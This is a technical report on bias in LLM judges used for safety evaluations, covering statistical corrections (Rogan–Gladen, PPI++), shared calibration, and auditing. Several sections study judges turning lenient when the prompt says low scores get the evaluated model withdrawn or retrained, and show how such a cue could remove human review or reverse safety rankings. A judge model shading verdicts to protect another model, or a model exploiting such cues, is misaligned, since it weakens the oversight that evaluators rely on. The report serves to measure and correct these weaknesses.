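| Feature tested | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| What the note does | States that the errors are present: 65% | Asks the judge to check for them: 22% |
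| Source | Domain expert: 80% | Earlier LLM judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62% | "Possibly": 22% |
| Position | System prompt: 77% | One of the assistant's turns: 43% |

A note that named a source but contained no claim had about the same effect as neutral text of the same length. This may help explain why the stakes prompts had small effects, since they were in the system prompt but contained no claim about whether an answer was safe. The judges and tasks differ too much to be sure.

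The direction of the bias also differed. On four of the five datasets, Brown and colleagues found it easier to make judges fail correct work than pass flawed work. On the database tasks, for example, a false note flipped 61% of correct pass verdicts and 34% of correct fail verdicts. LLM judges therefore do not seem to have a general tendency to become lenient under pressure.

Brown and colleagues did not compare two sets of runs without a note, so some of their flips are probably noise. If a judge gives the right verdict in 80% of runs, a correct majority in one set of three runs will be followed by a wrong majority in the next set 10% of the time, even without a note. Noise matters most for their weak note, whose writer admits to having only skimmed the work, because that note flipped only 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note. Noise cannot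 be large everywhere, though, because even the expert's note flipped only 10 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 393 correct verdicts on one set of programming tasks.

### A verdict-only experiment that measures the hidden part

A better version of the stakes experiment could measure hidden shifts in a judge that returns only text. It would use about 400 correct, incorrect and jailbroken answers from the two safety benchmarks. People who have not seen the judges' verdicts would first label each answer safe or unsafe, so that c and d′ can be calculated.

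There would be seven prompts. One is the original baseline. Two add neutral context with the same length, capitals and tone, for example that an archive will list the evaluated models alphabetically. The other four separate the possible motives:

| Consequence in the prompt | If the judge favours the evaluated model | If any mention of stakes makes it lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores get the model withdrawn | More lenient | More lenient |
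| High scores get the model deployed | More lenient | More lenient |
| High scores get the model withdrawn | Stricter | More lenient |
| Low scores get the model deployed | Stricter | More lenient |

The original experiment covered only the first two rows, where both explanations predict the same result. The last two rows need a plausible scenario, such as a test programme that switches off models once they have passed.

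The judge would assess each answer 14 times with each prompt, always in a new conversation. All prompts would use the same sampling settings, with a temperature near 1 if the API allows it. The researcher would send the requests in random order to one host at one numerical precision. The test would require 39,200 verdicts per judge, which would cost about $470 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The repeated runs with the baseline prompt would also provide the repeat baseline at no extra cost.

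To isolate the hidden part, the researcher splits the 14 runs into two halves:

1. Use the first seven runs to find each answer's majority verdict with a stakes prompt and with the neutral prompts.
2. Keep the answers whose majority verdict is the same in both conditions.
3. Use the other seven runs to calculate how much the share of UNSAFE verdicts changed on those answers.
4. Swap the two halves, repeat the calculation and average the results.

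This average estimates the shift that comparing majority verdicts would miss. Using separate runs to choose the answers avoids selection bias. On close calls, the majority of seven runs will sometimes differ from the judge's usual verdict, so the researcher should repeat the analysis on answers where at least six of the seven runs agree in each condition. The researcher can also detect large shifts in opposite directions across answers by multiplying each answer's changes in the two halves and averaging the products.

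If 10% of verdicts change on repetition and the true shifts have a standard deviation of 8 points across answers, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 1.6 points. The average shift on HarmBench for these three answer types was 3.4 points.

Before relying on this method for a closed judge, a researcher could test it on Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. These judges give their verdict first, so their logprobs show how far the probability of UNSAFE moved on each answer. If the shift estimated from sampled verdicts agrees with the average shift in the logprobs, the method works for judges that answer directly. This comparison doesn't work for reasoning judges, so the researcher would have to check the estimate against a second, independent set of runs.

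## How judge bias changes evaluation results

Most readers of a benchmark see only a summary of the judge's verdicts, such as the share of a model's answers that an LLM judge called unsafe. The judge's errors distort this share in a predictable way, so a researcher who knows the error rates can correct it. But the correction will be wrong if a cue in the actual evaluation makes the judge's error rates differ from the ones used to correct the share.

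### From verdicts to a published rate

Let θ be the true share of unsafe answers. The judge flags an unsafe answer with probability q₁, and passes a safe answer with probability q₀. In signal detection terms, q₁ is H and q₀ is 1 − F. Flags come from two groups, the unsafe answers that the judge catches and the safe answers that it flags by mistake, so the observed rate is

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

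Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of unsafe answers (q₁ = 0.90) and correctly passes 95% of safe ones (q₀ = 0.95). If the true share of unsafe answers, θ, is 30%, the judge correctly flags 27% of all answers and wrongly flags another 3.5%, for an observed rate of 30.5%. This is close to the true rate only because the wrongly flagged safe answers nearly offset the missed unsafe ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the observed rate is too high when θ is below (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. For this judge, the two errors cancel when θ is about 33%.

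| True unsafe rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 89% |
| 60% | 56% | 96% |

When failures are rare, most of the failures a judge flags can be false alarms even if the judge is fairly accurate. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers and students. LLM judges monitored the products for failures, including risks to student safety, but only 0.6% of their flags were right, so analysts spent their time on false alarms instead of real failures.

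### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.30, the true rate. The researcher estimates q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

The denominator is Youden's J, which equals H − F. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the observed gap between them is J times the true gap. A judge with a J of 0.5 would make a 10-point gap look like 5 points.

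Dividing by J also magnifies random error. With n answers in the test, m₀ labelled safe answers and m₁ labelled unsafe ones, the standard error is approximately

(1/J) × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]

For the judge above, 1,000 test answers and 100 labels each for safe and unsafe answers give a 95% interval of about 25% to 35%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Here, the best mix is about 17 safe answers for every ten unsafe ones.

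Correcting for judges' known errors can improve accuracy more than adding judges. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, modelling each judge's bias with five labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise:

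1. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the researcher calculates the share they call unsafe.
2. The judge evaluates this sample and the remaining answers.
3. The researcher adjusts the human share by λ times the difference between the judge's two rates.

As a formula,

θ̂ = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

If people call 28% of the sample unsafe, and the judge flags 29% of the sample and 30.5% of the rest, the sample probably contains slightly too few unsafe answers. Multiplying the judge's 1.5-point difference by a λ of 0.84 and adding the result raises the estimate from 28% to 29.3%.

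Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the value of λ that minimises the variance is approximately θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]. If J is close to zero, so is λ, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. A poor judge therefore does less damage to PPI++ than to Rogan–Gladen, where it makes the denominator small. The disadvantage of PPI++ is that each new model needs its own labelled answers.

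### A cue that appears only in the real run

Both corrections assume that the judge behaves the same way in the calibration and the real run. Suppose the researcher calibrates the judge with an ordinary prompt, but in the real run adds a statement that low scores will get the model withdrawn. The judge becomes more lenient, so q₁ falls to 0.85 and q₀ rises to 0.965. The change is mostly a shift in the judge's threshold, since the criterion, c, rises by 0.21 while discrimination, d′, falls by only 0.08.

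If 30% of answers are still unsafe, the judge now flags 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.035 = 27.95% of them. With the old error rates, the correction gives

(0.2795 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.27

The corrected estimate of 27% is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate. PPI++ has the same problem, with an estimate of about 27.9% if the human and judge rates in the calibration sample are 30% and 30.5%.

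More data narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias in the estimate. With 10,000 answers and 1,000 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate would run from about 25.3% to 28.7%, which excludes the true rate.

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers from the real run and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts on those answers. The error rates from this comparison give the correct result, (0.2795 + 0.965 − 1) / 0.815 = 0.30. Using the same run also protects against changes in the judge over time. The AI data company Scale reports in *smoothing out llm variance* that results from identical tests changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next.

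The human labels need checking too. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that an expert working alone relabel a random 10% of the items a week later, without seeing the earlier labels.

### When two models share a calibration set

Labels are expensive, so a researcher may estimate the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model. Lee and colleagues point out that this is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler tested what happens if the verdict also depends on which model wrote the answer.

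In Fiedler's simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other, and the judge had the same error rate on correct and incorrect answers. When J was 0.3 for the first model (the judge was right 65% of the time), the uncorrected comparison was already biased. Using one calibration set for both models added a bias that grew with the difference in J. Once J was 0.3 higher for the second model, this shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, produced intervals that contained the true gap close to 95% of the time.

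Fiedler also used real answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B were the judges. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for the test.

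The shared Rogan–Gladen correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new challenger. It used as many labels as PPI++ and half as many as the separate Rogan–Gladen correction. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
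| Mathematics, Mistral | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
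| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true gap | | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval −49 to −19). Mistral accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction treated Mistral as accepting nearly all correct answers from both models, so it counted the correct Gemma answers that Mistral rejected as errors. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, but the true accuracy was 77%.

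Fiedler derives a formula for this bias. If model A borrows model B's calibration, the bias in A's estimated accuracy is

[θ_A × (q₁ for A − q₁ for B) − (1 − θ_A) × (q₀ for A − q₀ for B)] / J_B

For Gemma in biology, this gives −46 points. The rest of the error comes from chance differences between the calibration and test questions.

The separate Rogan–Gladen correction avoided the confident mistake, but its interval for biology with Mistral ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled sample, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

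Some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable verdicts, because Fiedler's prompt told the judges to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key shows only whether the final letter was right. If Gemma reached a correct answer with thin reasoning, a "no" from a judge could be reasonable. The wrong sign is still a danger, since a researcher using this judge to estimate accuracy would have published it.

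### Why J can miss a moved threshold

Fiedler recommends reporting q₁, q₀ and J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, using the same calibration for the models is hard to defend. Evaluators should also state which correction they use, whether the models share calibration data and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

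However, the difference in J is a poor way to detect a moved threshold. When a judge becomes more lenient, q₁ falls and q₀ rises, so their sum may hardly change. In the unsafe-answer example, J falls only from 0.85 to 0.815. But in the bias formula, these opposite changes add up instead of cancelling out.

Judge bias also affected Fiedler's results. On engineering questions, Mistral accepted more of Gemma's answers than Qwen's, both right (71% against 65%) and wrong (36% against 20%). The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet using the same correction for both models exaggerated a 1.2-point gap to 20.8 points. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J also included zero, but the interval for the difference in q₁ did not. Researchers should therefore check separately whether the judge's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers differ between models.

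Style is one reason a judge's error rates might differ between models. Soumik tested five judges in *Judging the Judges* and found that most preferred markdown answers to plain prose. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was no more than 0.04. Reusing error rates measured on a model that writes plain prose would not remove the advantage of a model that uses headings and lists.

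### How a small shift can reverse a safety ranking

A cue can change the order of models only if it affects some models' scores more than others. The effect was uneven across answer types in the stakes experiment by Gupta and colleagues, where the retraining prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate of UNSAFE verdicts by more points on subtly harmful answers than on openly harmful ones.

Imagine two models that answer 100 HarmBench questions each. Model X gives 40 subtly harmful answers and 60 good ones, while model Y gives 13 openly harmful answers and 87 good ones. Applying Qwen's measured rates to these answers gives:

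| Judge's prompt | Model X called unsafe | Model Y called unsafe | Apparently safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated consequence | 21.5% | 21.2% | Y |
| Low scores lead to retraining | 17.5% | 18.7% | X |

The models are invented and Qwen's rates are uncertain, so this example shows only that shifts of this size can reverse a close ranking. X gives three times as many harmful answers as Y, but without the cue their raw rates make them look almost equally safe.

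More precise statistics do not fix judge bias. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, argue that poorly designed judge benchmarks can produce rankings that look highly certain but are largely noise. They propose measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric explains. A low share means something other than the stated criteria is influencing the result.

### Does a shift matter if no verdict changes?

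If an evaluation uses only the verdicts of a judge that answers directly at temperature 0, a hidden shift that leaves the judge's most likely verdicts unchanged does no harm, because the published rate stays the same.

The objection fails when the judge samples its verdicts, because q₁ is then the judge's average probability of flagging an unsafe answer. If a cue lowers this probability from 95% to 60% on every unsafe answer, UNSAFE is still the most likely verdict on each one, but q₁ falls by 35 points. Taking a majority vote over seven runs makes the drop smaller but doesn't remove it, since at a 60% probability per run the vote would flag only 71% of the unsafe answers.

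Voting rules stricter than a majority can make hidden shifts worse. To reduce false alarms, MagicSchool began flagging an output only if the judge failed it in every one of several runs. It also softened the rubrics and chose a suitable judge model for each type of failure. Russell reports that these changes together removed 99% of confirmed false alarms and raised the share of flags that were correct from 0.6% to 49%.

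If a failure counts only when the judge flags it in all five runs, a failure that the judge flags 99% of the time has a 95% chance of being counted. For one flagged 90% of the time, the chance is only 59%, although a majority vote would almost always catch it. MagicSchool's judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures. But those cases are probably far from the threshold, so they may not reveal a loss of sensitivity to less obvious failures.

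The objection is weaker still when a system uses a score or probability instead of the verdict.

**Best-of-N selection.** A system can generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

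Landesberg found that two answers to the same prompt had the same score in 67% of comparisons, so a tiny shift could often decide the winner. If four answers all score 90 and a fake citation adds one point to one of them, that answer wins every time instead of one time in four under random tie-breaking. All four would still pass a threshold of 90 or lower. Landesberg did not add cues such as fake citations to the answers, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

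On 7,000 pairs, comparing answers directly cut the share of ties from 60% to 4% and raised the achieved improvement from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs were easy controls. Pairwise judging leaves fewer ties that a small bias could break, but it also makes position bias possible.

Judge bias can affect training when the judge's probability that an answer passes is used as the reward. Suppose four answers to a prompt all pass, three with a probability of 0.80 and one, written in a confident tone, with 0.85. A pass/fail reward would treat them equally, but the probability reward favours the confident answer.

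Some training methods subtract the average reward for the prompt and divide by the standard deviation. If a judge scores four equally good answers the same, except for a bonus to one for its confident tone, that answer gets a reward of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Even a bonus of 0.01 would produce these rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the bonus. Real answers differ in quality, which usually makes a small bias less important. Landesberg says that poor selection among answers is likely to affect training, but did not measure this effect.

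**Routing by confidence.** Suppose a system sends an answer to a person unless the judge is at least 90% sure that it is safe. A cue that raises the judge's confidence from 85% to 95% then removes the human check, even though the verdict was SAFE both times. When Apollo Research (2026) had models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI agents' work, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher ratings than Claude Sonnet and Opus. Apollo Research notes that such differences matter when scores determine which failures trigger alerts or human review. A threshold chosen for one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

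### Google's guidance on auditing judges

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges in October 2026. None of the method's checks requires token probabilities, but one requires human labels.

| Check | What it needs | Would it catch the cue that made the judge lenient? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same items and measure how much the scores vary | Verdicts or scores | Only if the researcher compares runs with and without the cue |
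| Compare verdicts with those of human experts, correcting for chance agreement | Verdicts and human labels | Only if the experts label answers from the real run |
| Use a separate judge for each criterion | Verdicts or scores | Not by itself |
| Compare at least two models on the same outputs | Verdicts or scores | Only if the cue affects the models differently |

The second check addresses the common mistake of relying on raw agreement with experts. If 95 of 100 answers are good and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all five bad answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, and J would both be zero.

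Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common unsafe answers are. For the judge with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.95, kappa is 0.85 if 30% of answers are unsafe but only 0.25 if 1% are. Reporting q₁ and q₀ avoids this problem and gives readers the numbers they need for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Researchers can also check a judge using only its verdicts by showing it two identical answers, which should produce a tie. Usami and colleagues ran this check on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, including safety tasks. With a strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one copy over the other, but it chose the better of two different answers only 59% of the time. In a larger test, another judge passed overall but picked the better answer on only 58 of 154 tasks that required following precise instructions. A judge can therefore pass an audit on average and still be unreliable on the kind of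 task a researcher cares about.
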